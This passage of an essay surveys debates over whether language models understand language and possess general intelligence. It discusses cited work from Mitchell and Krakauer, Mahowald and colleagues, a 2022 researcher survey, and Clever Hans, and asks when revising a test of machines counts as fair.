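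In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box, since engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism fully explains what the models do, so there is no need to invoke understanding.

But knowing how a model was trained is different from knowing what it learned to do, which is why researchers have to change a model's activity to find out how it tracks beliefs. The argument would also imply that nobody had ever understood anything if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, and we would not accept that conclusion. A complete explanation in terms of small parts can be compatible with a true description of what the whole is doing.

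In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say the comment succeeds only by lowering the standard. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, a system must cope reliably with new conditions, so high scores on well-known tests are not enough. For example, they describe a study in which models often gave news sources the same ratings as people did. When the evidence was thin, people held back, but models still tended to give confident ratings.

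That is a good reason to doubt that giving the same answers means using the same judgment. Later events have weakened another part of their reply, in which they played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques applied to isolated problems, some of them merely obscure. Within months, models had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, argues that the question is badly posed because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

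### More than one kind of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer took a similar view of understanding in 2023. As Keller and Eisenmann summarise it, they describe human understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are mental models of the world and of oneself. Language models might have a different kind, based on statistical patterns in more data than any person could absorb. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that the statistical kind would work best on problems where much recorded knowledge is available, and the human kind on problems with little data but a strong causal structure.

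This proposal does not force a choice between "just like us" and "nothing at all". It also predicts that people should do better when there is little data and the rules are definite, but some recent results count against this. The ARC-AGI-3 games meet both conditions, yet the best models now finish them in fewer moves than people do. Results on physical reasoning about everyday scenes fit the prediction better, since people still had a clear lead in CogGym.

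In a paper on language and thought, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. In people, the two depend on largely separate parts of the brain. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a stroke, can still do arithmetic and play chess.

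Fluent writing is therefore poor evidence of good thinking, and a model that makes reasoning mistakes may still have learned the language. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly mastered formal language skills but were inconsistent at functional ones. Models have since become much better at reasoning, partly through training that goes beyond predicting text, which fits the idea that the two skills need different training. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum likewise argues that intelligence involves far more than language.

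Others think the remaining gap is in grounding and experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that models have functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied and conscious kind. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute humanity's greatest achievements to a combination of language, invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. They think chatbots lack only the last two. If they are right, the traits that distinguish people from chatbots are ones that many other animals also have.

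### Where people draw the line

Specialists are split too. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language processing. They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who answered, 51% said it could. The share rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from other data, such as images, so grounding mattered to some researchers. The survey did not define "non-trivial", so two people could agree about everything a model does and still give opposite answers.

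People outside the field also seem to care about more than performance. Chen and colleagues describe an "artificial empathy paradox", in which a sympathetic message loses value once the reader learns that a machine wrote it. The message is the same, so readers must be responding to what they believe about its source.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. AI enthusiasts have long complained that critics dismiss each ability as soon as a machine acquires it, and this experiment seems to demonstrate that habit.

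This result supports the complaint less strongly than it seems to. If participants thought the question was about what sets people apart, it was reasonable to change their answers, because a machine that can write poetry makes poetry less distinctive. The change is harder to justify if they thought the question was about what a person must have, since an advance in AI does not change people. Participants were also rating attributes, not judging whether a particular machine had passed a test. The result shows that people's idea of humanity depends partly on what they compare it with, but it does not show that critics of AI have revised their standards unfairly.

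### When changing the test is fair

Oscar Pfungst gave the horse Clever Hans a fair test when he brought in questioners who did not know the answer, though Hans's admirers could have accused him of changing the standard. Pfungst had a specific idea of how Hans might have passed earlier tests without doing arithmetic, and a horse that could do arithmetic would have passed the new test too.

The same two conditions justify many of the changes that researchers have made to tests of machines. The speckle in the IntPhys videos let models succeed without intuitive physics, and removing it did not make the test harder for a model that understood objects. Ullman's altered stories meet the first condition but only partly meet the second, because people also found them harder than the originals. A fair revision should apply to people too, so if a few inconsistent answers show that a model lacks a concept,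 they should show the same about a student.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) helps explain why such revisions are sometimes necessary. It argues that we look for understanding in others because it is a quick guide to how far their competence will extend beyond the cases they have learned from, and so to whom we can trust and learn from. We ask someone to explain a principle or handle a changed case, and if they can, we expect them to cope with much else. When a machine can give the explanation but not cope with the rest, asking for one is no longer a good guide to wider competence. The Fields medallists' view that famous problems are only a proxy for understanding is a revision of this kind.

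A machine's success sometimes shows that a task does not require the ability it was thought to require. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and chess programs showed that it did not. But someone who draws this conclusion about every task a machine masters can no longer test the claim that machines lack intelligence. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Bender and Koller did in effect when they predicted that the octopus could not help with the bear.

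Supporters can also change the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the Nature comment replaces a demanding definition of general intelligence with an easier one. The charge is partly fair, since the older definition emphasised coping with new environments, but the term has never had one agreed meaning. Searle cannot be accused of changing his standard, because in 1980, when no computer could hold a decent conversation, he had already said that even a perfect conversation would not persuade him that a computer understood.
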